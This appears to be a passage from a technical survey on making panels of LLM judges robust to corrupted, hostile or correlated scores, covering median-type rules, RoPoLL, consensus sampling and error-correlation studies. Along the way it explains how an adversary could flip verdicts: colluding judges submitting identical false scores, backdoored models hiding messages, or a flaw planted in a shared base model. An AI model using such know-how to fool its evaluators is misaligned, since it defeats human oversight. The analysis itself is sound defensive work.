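### When the adversary chooses which scores to replace

So far the corrupted judges have been a random sample. An adversary that picks which scores to replace, like the strong adversary described earlier, needs fewer of them. Altschuler and colleagues, who call it malicious, prove that it can move a median to the point where the share of honest scores below it is ½ − ε or ½ + ε. For normal scores, the threshold becomes

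ε* = Φ(Δ/2σ) − ½,

which is 19.1% at σ = 1 and 9.9% at σ = 2. For a majority vote the threshold is s − ½, so an answer with 70% honest support can lose after the adversary switches 20% of the votes, compared with 28.6% under random corruption.

The threshold for the mean also falls, because turning one of A's tens into a zero lowers A's total by ten points, while turning a random score into a zero lowers it by seven on average. No replacement can change a score by more than S, so the threshold for the mean cannot fall below Δ/(2S), which is 5% here. With σ = 1 there are few tens or zeros to replace, and the threshold is 6.7%.

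| Rule and adversary | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, random judges | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Median, random judges | 27.7% | 16.5% | 9.0% |
| Majority of preferences, random judges | 34.2% | 21.7% | 12.3% |
| Mean, chosen scores | 6.7% | about 5% | about 5% |
| Median, chosen scores | 19.1% | 9.9% | 5.0% |
| Majority of preferences, chosen judges | 26.0% | 13.8% | 7.0% |

All these figures assume a true margin of one point out of ten, and the normal approximation is less reliable in the last column. Real margins can be much smaller. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that deleting 0.003% of the votes was enough to change the leader on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' choices between two answers.

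Huang and colleagues' method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, deletes the votes that most support the leader, and then recalculates the ranking exactly. Any reversal it finds is therefore real, but it can miss a smaller set of votes that would also work, so the true threshold could be lower. An adversary that reverses votes instead of deleting them would need fewer, since changing a win into a loss shifts the gap roughly twice as much as removing the win. Rankings from MT-bench, a set of carefully written prompts with expert raters, were notably harder to overturn. Sensitivity also depended on the gap between the models, as the formulas suggest, so a near tie at the top of a leaderboard has almost no tolerance for bad votes, whatever ranking rule is used.

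### The allowance for sampling error

A flip threshold describes what happens on average, or with unlimited scores. With a finite panel, random variation can reverse the comparison even when the fraction of bad scores is below the threshold. If five of 100 judges with σ = 2 give A a zero and B a ten, the expected margin between the means shrinks from 1 point to 0.45. A should still win, but the chance that B comes out ahead rises from about 2 in 10,000 to about 5%. A pipeline that can accept at most a 5% chance of error can therefore tolerate only about 5% bad scores with 100 judges, which is well below the flip threshold of 9.1%.

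The median's advantage over the mean also depends on whether any scores are corrupted. With 100 honest judges, the median picks the wrong answer about 0.24% of the time, twelve times as often as the mean, because it uses normally distributed scores less efficiently. With five hostile judges, the median's error rate is about 2%, less than half the mean's.

Altschuler and colleagues prove a guarantee for the median that holds for any confidence level and does not require normal scores. With n scores, of which each is corrupt with probability ε, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the recorded median lies between the honest quantiles at ½ − t and ½ + t, where

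t = ε/(2(1 − ε)) + √(2 ln(2/δ)/n).

The second term allows for chance. In the running example with σ = 2, guaranteeing the right order with 95% confidence takes about 900 scores per answer if none are corrupt, and about 4,700 if 10% are. These numbers are cautious, since about 35 uncorrupted, normally distributed scores per answer would reduce the error rate to 5%. But a panel of 3 to 13 judges is far too small for the guarantee to apply to a single close comparison.

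The number of scores needed to find the better answer rises steeply as corruption nears the threshold. Altschuler and colleagues subtract the adversary's largest possible shifts from the true margin and call the result the effective gap. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of scores needed grows with the inverse square of that gap, so halving the gap quadruples the number. If the gap is zero or negative, no method can guarantee better than a coin toss, even with unlimited scores.

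## Choosing the rule that combines the scores

A few extreme scores can distort the mean. The median withstands more corruption but uses honest scores less efficiently, and the trimmed mean and the median-of-means fall between the two. Both of these have proven limits on how far an adversary can move them, but they need dozens or hundreds of scores per answer, which a pipeline might collect from its users. A panel of 3 to 13 judges is too small for either and needs different rules.

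### Trimming extreme scores

Suppose an answer has 1,000 scores and an adversary can replace up to 20 of them, so ε is 2%. An ordinary trimmed mean might drop the 20 lowest and the 20 highest scores and average the other 960. The adversary does the most damage by replacing the 20 highest honest scores with zeros. The rule then drops the zeros and the next 20 highest honest scores, and averages the lowest 960 honest scores.

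If honest scores are roughly normal with standard deviation σ, that average lies about 0.09σ below the true mean. With a true mean of 7 and σ = 1, the trimmed mean is 0.09 points too low, while the ordinary mean would be 0.19 points too low. Trimming helps less as honest scores spread out, because it discards more of the honest top end.

Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Robust multivariate mean estimation*, prove a guarantee that does not depend on normal scores. Their version of the rule pulls extreme scores inward instead of dropping them:

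1. Split the scores into two halves of N each.
2. Set a trimming share τ = 8ε + 12 ln(4/δ)/N, where δ is the acceptable chance of failure.
3. In the first half, find the score that a share τ of the scores fall below and the score that a share τ exceed.
4. In the second half, move every score outside those two limits to the nearer limit, then average.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most a constant times

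σ(√ε + √(ln(1/δ)/N)).

This bound holds for any honest distribution with a finite variance, even if the adversary sees all the scores and knows the rule in advance. The second term is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as scores accumulate, but the first term does not shrink. Setting τ requires an upper limit on ε, and a limit that is too high only loosens the bound.

Lugosi and Mendelson also show that no rule can improve on the √ε term without further assumptions, because an adversary can imitate or erase a rare kind of honest score. If 980 raters give an answer a 7 and 20 give it a 0, the zeros might come from the few raters who noticed a dangerous error, which makes the true mean 6.86, or from an adversary, which makes it 7. The scores are identical either way. In the first case σ is about 1, so σ√ε is about 0.14, which is the gap between the two means. Dropping 20 scores from each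 end returns 7 in both cases, so a pipeline that trims safety scores may discard the ratings that flag a dangerous error.

When honest scores have thin tails, as normal scores do, the √ε improves to ε√ln(1/ε), which is much smaller for small ε.

The proof's constants are too large to use directly. In the example, with δ at 5%, τ is 26.5%, and the explicit bound, 10σ√τ, allows an error of about five standard deviations. At just under 5% corruption, the two limits meet and the rule stops working. The theorem shows how error grows with ε, but the exact calculation for normal scores is a better guide to the size of the error.

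### Averaging in blocks

The median-of-means splits the scores into K blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. It equals the ordinary mean when K is 1 and the median when each block holds one score. *Generalization Bounds in the Presence of Outliers* (Laforgue, Staerman and Clémençon, 2020) traces the method to independent inventions in the 1980s and works out how corruption affects the choice of K.

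If no scores are corrupted, a few blocks are enough. Laforgue and colleagues credit Devroye and colleagues with a result that bounds the error for any distribution with a finite variance, using about ln(1/δ) blocks, which is three for 95% confidence. The plain mean has no comparable guarantee at high confidence, because rare, enormous values can move it far from the true mean.

Tolerating more bad scores requires more blocks. One bad score can ruin a block's average, and an adversary who knows the blocks will put each bad score in a different one. Twenty bad scores can then ruin 20 blocks, so the median of the block averages is safe only if at least 21 other blocks are clean. That requires 41 blocks of about 24 scores each. A 21st bad score would ruin a majority of the blocks, so the breakdown point is 2.1%, far below the 50% of an ordinary median of the scores.

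| Blocks | Scores per block | Bad scores withstood in the worst case | Standard deviation of one block's average (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the mean) | 1,000 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 11 | about 90 | 5 | 0.21 |
| 41 | about 24 | 20 | 0.41 |
| 161 | about 6 | 80 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 (the median) | 1 | 499 | 2.00 |

Using fewer blocks reduces the noise but also the amount of corruption the rule can tolerate. As Laforgue and colleagues explain, the rule's guarantee under corruption is only as good as the average of a single clean block. The rule needs slightly more than 2εn blocks to withstand a contamination rate of ε, where n is the number of scores. Each block then holds about 1/(2ε) scores, and its average has a standard deviation of about σ√(2ε). The error therefore grows like σ√ε, as it does for the trimmed mean, so quadrupling the contamination rate doubles the error.

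The result can be inaccurate even below the breakdown point. Suppose the scores are unbounded, like the raw output of a reward model, and 20 bad scores pull 20 of the 41 block averages far down. The median is then the lowest of the 21 clean averages, which for σ = 2 is on average about 0.8 points below the true mean. If the adversary also pushes up the scores of a rival answer that is one point worse, the rival ranks higher at 2% corruption.

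On a scale from 0 to 10, the same attack is far weaker. Replacing a typical 7 with a zero lowers the average of a 24-score block by 0.3 points, and 20 such replacements lower both the median of the 41 block averages and the ordinary mean by about 0.14. At this block size, the median-of-means therefore adds no protection beyond what the scale already provides. It is more useful for combining reward models, whose outputs have no natural limits.

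The requirement of 41 blocks assumes that the adversary knows which scores share a block. If the pipeline shuffles the scores into blocks after the corruption, some bad scores will share a block. Twenty bad scores scattered at random over 41 blocks land in about 16 of them on average, leaving about 25 clean. With unlimited scores and σ = 2, the typical error falls from about 0.8 points to about 0.4. Shuffling before the corruption doesn't help if the adversary can see the resulting blocks.

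A clustering method called *K-bMOM* (2020) goes further and draws every block at random, so that a score may appear in several blocks or in none. Most blocks stay clean as long as

(1 − ε)^b > ½,

where b is the block size. At 2% corruption, blocks can hold up to 34 scores. The method's bound also gives the number of blocks needed. With ten scores per block, 23 random blocks contain a clean majority with at least 99% probability, whereas blocks of 24 would require 172, because each is much more likely to include a bad score.

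### Panels that score several qualities

Judges often return several scores, such as helpfulness, correctness and clarity. The simplest robust rule takes the median score for each quality separately, which statisticians call the coordinate-wise median. No-Harm-Jury, the panel of five models that scores medical advice, does this for seven kinds of harm. *No-Harm-Jury* reports that its judges score very differently, with Gemma3-27B scoring social harm at about twice the panel's average. With separate medians, a judge that exaggerates social harm can still contribute a sound score for privacy.

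The panel's final verdict is more exposed to manipulation than any one of its medians. The panel labels a response critical if any of its seven medians, one for each kind of harm, reaches 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. An adversary who wants a response labeled critical can therefore target whichever median is closest to the threshold, while one who wants to clear a dangerous response must lower every median that has reached it.

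Taking the median for each quality separately also misses some strange combinations of scores. Suppose two honest judges score an answer (7, 7) and (6, 6) on two qualities, and a hostile judge gives (10, 0). The honest average is (6.5, 6.5). The mean of all three is (7.7, 4.3), a straight-line distance of 2.5 points from the honest average. The coordinate-wise median is (7, 6), which is only 0.71 points away, but it combines the higher honest score on the first quality with the lower honest score on the second.

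If each judge's scores are plotted as a single point, the geometric median is the location with the smallest total distance to all the judges' points. When judges score only one quality, it is the ordinary median. In this example it is (6.44, 6.00), which is 0.50 from the honest average.

No simple formula gives the geometric median, so software usually finds it with the Weiszfeld iteration, published in 1937. The procedure starts from the mean and measures how far each judge's scores are from it. It then takes a weighted average, with each judge's weight equal to one divided by that distance, and repeats from the new average until the average stops moving. In the example, the hostile judge has a third of the weight in the initial mean, 20% in the first reweighted average, 12% in the second and about 4% at the end. Setting a small minimum distance prevents division by zero when the average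 lands on a judge's scores. The calculation takes microseconds, while a judge takes seconds to produce its scores.

When the geometric median reduces a judge's weight, it does so for every quality, even those the judge scored accurately. It also depends on the scale of the scores, so a quality scored out of 100 would dominate one scored out of 10 unless the pipeline rescales them first.

### What the geometric median guarantees

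RoPoLL, the method that Acharya and colleagues propose, replaces a judge panel's mean with the geometric median. Its theory rests on a geometric result from Stanislav Minsker. If at least a share 1 − α of the judges lie within distance r of the true scores, the geometric median lies within

r × (1 − α)/√(1 − 2α)

of them, wherever the remaining judges are. Here α covers the corrupted judges and any honest ones that stray further than r.

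The proof treats each judge as pulling the estimate toward its own scores with the same force at any distance. The pulls balance at the geometric median. If the estimate were far from the honest cluster, the honest judges would all pull in nearly the same direction, and the corrupted minority could not hold it in place. The formula comes from solving for the largest distance at which the two sides can still balance.

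| Corrupted share α | Geometric median's constant | Smallest worst-case error of any rule, with unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.01 | 0.14σ |
| 30% | 1.11 | 0.57σ |
| 45% | 1.74 | 1.34σ |

The constant stays close to 1 until corruption is severe, so r matters much more. With one corrupted judge out of three, the formula gives a maximum error of 1.15 times that of the less accurate honest judge. The factor is 1.34 with two corrupted judges out of five and 1.67 with four out of nine.

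The limit in the last column is half the largest separation at which two true scores are indistinguishable under Acharya and colleagues' condition. If judges score a single quality and their errors are normally distributed, the ordinary median achieves this limit. With d qualities, the geometric median's guarantee can be worse by a factor of about √d, or 2.2 for five qualities. The Tukey median avoids that factor but soon becomes impractical to compute as qualities are added.

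Acharya and colleagues state in their abstract for ICML 2026 that RoPoLL's error falls in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of judges. In the appendix of the full paper, however, they call an earlier theorem to that effect incorrect, and the corrected upper bound does not shrink as the panel grows. This correction agrees with the lower bound, which leaves a fixed error for any contamination rate above zero.

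The corrected theorem's probability guarantee is also weak for real panels. If 10% of judges are corrupt and the bound allows another 20% to stray by chance, it is guaranteed to hold with 95% probability only for panels of about 150 judges or more. For three judges, the guaranteed probability is 6%. Minsker's geometric result still applies to a small panel, but the theorem gives operators no assurance that enough of the judges are close to the truth.

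### Whole-number limits

If each judge independently fails on 30% of items, most judges will fail on some items by chance, even though the contamination rate is below one half.

| Judges | Bad judges withstood | Corrupted majority at a 10% rate | Corrupted majority at a 30% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2.8% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.9% | 16.3% |
| 9 | 4 | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 13 | 6 | under 0.01% | 6.2% |

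Adding judges helps much more when failures are rare. At a 30% failure rate, tripling the panel from three judges to nine only halves the risk. An even number of judges can increase the risk. With four judges at the same rate, two failures are enough to tie the vote, and the chance of at least two is 34.8%. These figures assume that judges fail independently, and shared faults would make corrupted majorities more common.

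If one judge in a three-judge panel is hostile on every item and the other two never fail, 33% of the scores are corrupted, but every item has an honest majority. If all three judges instead fail at random on 30% of items, slightly fewer scores are corrupted, but more than a fifth of the items have a corrupted majority.

### RoPoLL's experiments

Acharya and colleagues tested RoPoLL on four panels of three judges, formed from the 13 whose parser failures they had counted. Those 13 judges have between 4 billion and 675 billion parameters. They used three benchmarks for the tests. HelpSteer 2 has human ratings of five qualities on a scale from 0 to 4. HelpSteer 3 has human preferences, which the researchers converted to a single signed score. UltraFeedback has GPT-4's ratings of four qualities.

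They then replaced individual judges' scores at rates from 0% to 50%, in four ways. The first replaced them with zeros, as might happen when a parser fails. The second inverted the true scores, so that a 4 became a 0. The third, which they call cross-dimensional, gave each quality either the lowest or the highest possible score at random. The fourth drew enormous values from a distribution with no finite mean. They measured root-mean-square error against the reference scores.

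The geometric median helped against cross-dimensional corruption. On HelpSteer 2 at a 30% corruption rate, a panel of judges totalling 38 billion parameters had an error of about 1.45 with the mean and 1.18 with the geometric median, which is 19% lower using the same judges' scores. Mistral-Large-3, a single judge with 675 billion parameters, had an error of 1.55 when 30% of its own scores were corrupted. Comparing the panel with a single judge favours the panel, because a single judge has no other scores to fall back on, so the comparison between the two rules is fairer.

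Against zeros and inverted scores, the gap between the two rules was at most 0.3 for the panel that Acharya and colleagues examined most closely. They attribute this to corruption that leaves the mean unchanged, but replacing scores with zeros lowers the mean. A more likely reason is that judges that return zeros give identical scores. When two of three judges return all zeros, the geometric median is also all zeros, while the mean is a third of the honest judge's score. If honest judges were perfectly accurate and every failure produced zeros, the geometric median of three judges would have a lower mean squared error than the mean only at failure rates below one in six.

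Two judges with cross-dimensional corruption give random extreme scores that usually pull in different directions, so the geometric median can stay fairly close to the honest judge's scores even when that judge is outnumbered. Part of RoPoLL's advantage at 30% therefore depends on corrupted judges failing independently. A Byzantine adversary controlling two judges would have them submit the same false scores, and the geometric median would then return those scores exactly.

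On clean data, the geometric median's error exceeded the mean's by at most 6.4%, and by a median of 0.9%. Acharya and colleagues also replaced judges' scores with the true score plus unbiased random noise. All the rules became more accurate, presumably because the replacements were closer to the truth than the judges' own scores, and the mean did slightly better than the others. The geometric median's benefit thus comes from limiting the effect of biased scores, as the theory predicts.

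These tests used only artificial corruption, and they measured distance from reference scores instead of how often a panel picked the wrong answer. A combined score can move closer to the reference without changing any decision. Acharya and colleagues say the most important next step is to test on naturally occurring failures in a real alignment task.

### Whether the mean's bias is really unbounded

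The mean and the geometric median differed most in the experiments when the corrupted scores were enormous. With 40% corruption on HelpSteer 2, the mean's error was about 4,951 and the geometric median's was 9.2. Both errors exceed 8.9, the largest possible distance between two sets of five scores on the benchmark's 0-to-4 scale. A parser that rejected out-of-range scores would have prevented the attack, whichever rule the panel used.

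The proof that the mean's bias is unbounded has the same weakness. A judge that fails 10% of the time can move a three-judge panel's expected mean by one point only if its false score is 30 points from the truth, which is impossible on a ten-point scale. Acharya and colleagues write in an appendix that the parser confines scores to the scale, which rules out the arbitrarily large errors that the proof requires. Their data show that real parsers can let through scores slightly outside the scale, since the lowest recorded score on HelpSteer 2 was −1.

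Clipping moves any out-of-range score to the nearest end of the scale. This alone gives an ordinary average Maity and Mitra's guarantee of an error of order ε. If 2% of the scores on a ten-point scale are corrupted, the mean can then shift by at most 0.2 points. Rejecting impossible scores is usually better, because clipping turns a 900 into a 10 and still counts it.

Robust rules still help on a bounded scale, but less than originally claimed. In the earlier example, where zeros make up a tenth of answer A's scores, the mean falls by 0.7 points. The median falls by about 0.28 if honest scores have a standard deviation of 2, and by about twice that if it is 4. A robust rule may therefore reduce the damage by a factor of two or three, and by less when honest judges disagree widely. The original claim holds in full for reward models with unlimited outputs, so a pipeline that averages them should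 either limit the outputs or use a robust rule.

### Combining models instead of scores

All these rules need a judge to score the answer, but some faults are invisible to any judge. A model could hide a message in ordinary-looking text or plant a vulnerability in long code. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) compares how likely several models are to produce the answer instead of judging the answer itself.

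Their algorithm takes k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. In each round it picks a model at random and samples an answer. It then asks every model for the probability of producing that answer and accepts it with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).

If the algorithm accepts nothing in R rounds, it abstains. Suppose s = 2, and three models assign probabilities of 1%, 2% and 3% to an ordinary answer. The algorithm accepts that answer 75% of the time. If a hijacked model assigns a probability of 30% to its planted answer and the other two assign it 0.01% each, the algorithm accepts it 0.1% of the time.

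Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. This holds for any definition of "unsafe", and the pipeline can run without being given one. If two safe models each produce a certain backdoor once in a million answers, a pipeline that runs ten rounds outputs it at most ten times in a million, whatever the third model does. They also prove that no algorithm can achieve a better trade-off between worst-case risk and abstention.

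The drawback is that the algorithm sometimes abstains, and how often depends on how much the safe models' answers overlap. When two of three models are safe and their distributions overlap by 20%, the algorithm abstains at most 35% of the time with ten rounds and at most 10% with 22. Separately trained language models can have almost no overlap on long answers, because each can word the same thing in so many ways, and the algorithm would then nearly always abstain.

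In Kalai and colleagues' image experiment, consensus sampling worked under favourable conditions. Two of the three sources were ordinary samples from one image model, and the third hid a fictitious credit card number in its images. Choosing a source at random would return a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned no hidden numbers on 30 prompts, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. With only 30 prompts, however, the true failure rate could be as high as 12%, and the hostile source was unusually easy to catch because it assigned all its probability to its own image.

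Overlap is much less of a problem for short outputs such as verdicts, so a pipeline could apply the same algorithm to its judges. Suppose two honest judges pass an answer with probabilities of 90% and 80%, and a hostile judge always fails it. With s set to two, one round returns a pass 40% of the time, a fail 15% and no verdict 45%. Among the verdicts returned, 73% are passes, compared with 57% from a judge chosen at random. A majority vote would do about as well, passing the answer 72% of the time, so the main gain is that the algorithm can abstain, which lets the pipeline send the answer to a trusted evaluator.

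A follow-up paper, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), criticises consensus sampling for abstaining too often and proposes a variant that always returns an answer. If every round fails, the variant shortlists the rejected answers that came closest to acceptance. For each of these, it adds up the n − s highest probabilities assigned by the n models, then returns the answer with the largest sum. The paper reports better safety and usefulness in its experiments, but its proof requires enough rounds to make this fallback very rare and also limits the number of rounds to n.

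The fallback can favour the answers that consensus sampling is meant to exclude. Suppose two safe models have no answers in common and a hostile model always produces the same planted answer. Every round fails, and after two rounds the shortlist contains both rejected answers. The planted answer has 100% probability under the hostile model, so the variant returns it whenever that model was picked in either round. That happens 56% of the time, compared with 33% for picking a single model at random.

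## Checking whether the judges fail together

Nine judges that each fail on 10% of items produce a corrupted majority only 0.1% of the time, provided they fail independently. The probability guarantees for robust aggregation rules mostly depend on the same assumption. Operators can test for independence with a few hundred trusted labels. In the panels that researchers have tested so far, the judges' failures were far from independent.

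### Measuring the dependence

The first step is to mark every judge right or wrong on the same trusted labels, which gives each judge an error record of ones and zeros. The second is to correlate the records for every pair of judges. If two judges err at rates p₁ and p₂, and err together at rate p₁₂, the correlation is

φ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two judges are each wrong on 30 of 100 items. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 9. If they are both wrong on 17, φ is (0.17 − 0.09)/0.21, or 0.38.

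The last step turns the average correlation into a number of judges. When k judges have errors of variance σ² and average correlation φ, their mean error has variance σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. For n independent judges it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The formula comes from survey sampling, where Leslie Kish used it in 1965 for respondents who resemble their neighbours. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to a panel of nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391. The panel carries as much information as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. Five judges already give 1.96, and adding judges with the same correlation cannot raise the total above 1/φ = 2.56.

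Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derive the same formula for numerical scores. In the running example, averaging 25 independent judges with errors of about 2 points puts the worse answer ahead 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.391 it would happen 29% of the time, which is not much better than the 36% for a single judge. (This treats a judge's errors on the two answers as unrelated. Leniency that raised both scores would cancel out.)

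### The nine-judge study

Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On two of the three datasets, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. On the third, they picked the more likely of two explanations. Kohli took 1,000 items from each dataset. Every item had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct.

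On the first dataset, the panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time. It was right about 94% of the time in a simulation where the judges kept their individual error patterns but voted independently. The best single judge scored 71.8%, almost the same as the panel. On the other two datasets, the best judge beat the panel, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items in the first dataset, compared with less than one item in a thousand expected if their errors were independent. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time.

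Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the options and raising the sampling temperature barely changed the effective number. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. On RewardBench, a set of preference pairs, the effective number was 1.99, so the result is not limited to one kind of question.

Some of the judges' apparent failures may be errors in the labels. Afrin and Shihab prove that noise in the reference labels looks exactly like an error shared by all the judges, because a wrong label makes every accurate judge appear wrong. Of the 51 items that all nine of Kohli's judges missed, 36 came from the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most, and on 22 fewer than half the people supported the reference label. But ambiguity can't explain all the shared failures, because the panel's effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80%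 of people agreed.

Kohli found that the estimate stabilizes with 200 to 300 labelled items. If the labels are unreliable, Afrin and Shihab suggest using two independent sets of labels and correlating one judge's errors measured against the first set with another judge's errors measured against the second, so that the same label mistakes don't affect both judges' measured errors.

### What different model families contribute

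*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri et al., 2026), a study from Amazon, used a much larger panel to check 12,726 product descriptions. The panel had 21 configurations, made up of seven models from different families with three prompts each. Errors correlated at 0.53 on average within a family and 0.34 across families, and the whole panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Three judges from three families averaged 91.8% accuracy, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

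This panel scored 95.2%, against 92.1% for its best member, so voting can still help when the effective number is low. The comparison somewhat favours the panel, because Scarinci and colleagues accepted 89% of the reference labels without human review when the panel's vote agreed with them.

Family mattered less in Kohli's study, where the average correlation was about 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the most accurate judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Neither company had publicly stated any direct relationship between them. Having different providers is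 therefore weak evidence that judges err independently.

Lower correlation also doesn't guarantee fewer shared mistakes. Rearranging the definition of φ gives the rate at which two judges err together:

p₁₂ = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

A judge from another family may reduce φ but make more errors, which cancels the benefit. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested this on 15 open models, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models across families instead of within them lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share of false claims that both accepted rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

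The effective number of judges must be calculated from the correlation between their errors. Acharya and colleagues recorded whether each judge in their RoPoLL experiments came close to the reference scores, and found correlations of 0.45–0.53 between judges on this measure, which makes a panel of three worth only about 1.5 judges. They also put the correlation between raw scores, 0.49–0.71, into the formula for the largest possible effective number. That is a mistake, because judges' raw scores also correlate when they track real quality. The formula would count a whole panel of perfect judges as a single judge, because their raw scores would have a correlation of 1.

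### Why agreement cannot replace trusted labels

If every judge gives long answers an extra point, the scores are identical to those accurate judges would give if long answers really were a point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that judges' scores alone cannot reveal any error that all the judges share. Disagreement measures only the errors that differ from judge to judge, and averaging already reduces those.

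Asking the same question in different ways has a similar weakness. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 several versions of financial exam questions. Sixty percent of the wrong answers were on questions that a model answered very consistently across versions. The two models shared 159 of these consistent errors, about 3.5 times the 45 expected if their errors were independent. Some of the excess is presumably due to questions that are hard for any model, but the shared errors would pass an agreement filter whatever their cause.

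Gorbett and colleagues found a partial check that needs no labels. They present a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two judges both accept both claims, they must share an error. On three datasets, the check proved that at least 2–11% of the claims that both models in a typical pair accepted were false. The true share, measured with labels, was 8–37%. The check misses cases where both judges accept the false claim and reject the true one, because neither judge contradicts itself.

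### Honest errors and hostile control

The effective number measures how much honest errors overlap, not how many sources an adversary must corrupt to control the vote. Kohli's panel carries about two votes' worth of information, but an adversary who has to compromise each judge separately still needs five of the nine to be sure of a majority.

Suppose five of nine judges run on one base model and the other four each run on a different one. Scarinci and colleagues measured correlations of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. With those values, the average correlation over all 36 pairs is 0.39 and the effective number of judges is 2.17, almost the same as for Kohli's panel. But an adversary who plants a flaw in the shared base model controls five of the nine votes, so corrupting one of the five base models (20%) is enough to decide every verdict.

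If each base model gets one vote, the requirement rises to three of the five. The table shows the effect when each base model independently has a 5% chance of being compromised.

| Panel of nine judges | Base models needed for a majority | Chance of a hostile majority |
|---|---|---|
| Nine separate base models | 5 of 9 | 0.003% |
| Five judges on one base model, four on others | 1 of 5 | 5% |
| The same panel with one vote per base model | 3 of 5 | 0.12% |

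A planted flaw that has no effect on ordinary items produces no errors to correlate, so error records cannot show who could take over a panel of judges. Operators therefore have to trace where their judges come from as well as measure how they perform.

### A cause that reaches every judge

Some inputs mislead several judges at once, and so can a faulty parser or a badly written rubric that all the judges share. Suppose one such cause makes every judge wrong on 5% of items, and on the remaining items each judge fails independently 10% of the time. A panel of three then has a wrong majority on 7.7% of items, and a panel of nine on 5.1%. Adding more judges can't bring the rate below 5%. Using the median or the geometric median doesn't help, because both need most judges to be right, and on those 5% of items every judge is wrong.

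Average correlation is a poor guide to this floor. In the example, φ is 0.31 and nine judges have an effective number of 2.6. The same error rates and correlations could arise without any common cause if items varied in difficulty. Under a standard model of such variation, the beta-binomial, all nine judges would be wrong together on about 0.5% of items instead of 5%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found a similar gap on open-ended mathematics, code and science questions, where all the models were wrong together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as pairwise correlations implied.

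It is better to directly count the items that every judge gets wrong. Any method that picks one of the judges' answers will also get these items wrong, so their share is the lowest error rate it can achieve. If there are none among 300 randomly chosen labelled items, we can be 95% confident that the true share is below 1%.

Even if the judges rarely all fail on the same question, a majority vote can still be wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions, and at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. The majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, an average of 87% of them chose the same wrong option.

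### Whether better aggregation helps

Ignoring dependence between judges can produce confident mistakes. Suppose nine judges are each right 80% of the time, and a pass and a fail are equally likely beforehand. Five judges vote pass and four vote fail. If all nine are independent, a pass is correct with 80% probability. If the five are copies of one judge, they count as one vote against four, and a fail is correct with 98% probability. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) shows that assuming independence can give the wrong label with near-certainty even when every judge's accuracy is known, and proposes rules that discount redundant agreement.

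Kohli found little benefit from replacing the majority vote. One alternative estimated each judge's error pattern from the votes alone, and another weighted judges by their accuracy on trusted labels. Across four datasets, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. Weights based on the correlations between judges closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on another dataset from 88.7% to 86.2%.

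*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from modelling the shared causes of error, which it calls confounders. For numerical scores, its method separates direct links between particular judges from a few hidden factors that affect many judges' scores. It assumes that the strongest hidden factor is quality and the others are biases, such as a preference for long answers, and weights the judges accordingly.

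With panels of 11 to 20 small models, CARE reduced the average error by up to 26.8% (25% in an earlier workshop version, *From Many Voices to One*). The 26.8% reduction is relative to a majority vote on one dataset, where a plain average was already much better than the vote and CARE improved on the plain average by 9%. Compared with the best competing method on each of six scoring datasets, CARE reduced the error by 3% to 25%. On preference data, the results depended heavily on which variant of CARE was used. On one dataset, the version for numerical scores was right 54% of the time, a majority vote 63%, and the version for discrete verdicts 70%.

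The two studies conflict less than they appear to from their headline figures. Kohli's 11% is a share of the distance to an ideal panel, and in that case it amounted to about 7% fewer errors. Kohli did not test CARE, but argues that it faces the same limit because no weighting can get a third independent vote from judges who amount to about two. That argument is too strong. Suppose one judge adds a point to long answers and another adds two, and both are otherwise accurate. Their errors are perfectly correlated, so their effective number is one, yet doubling the first score and subtracting the second gives the true quality exactly.

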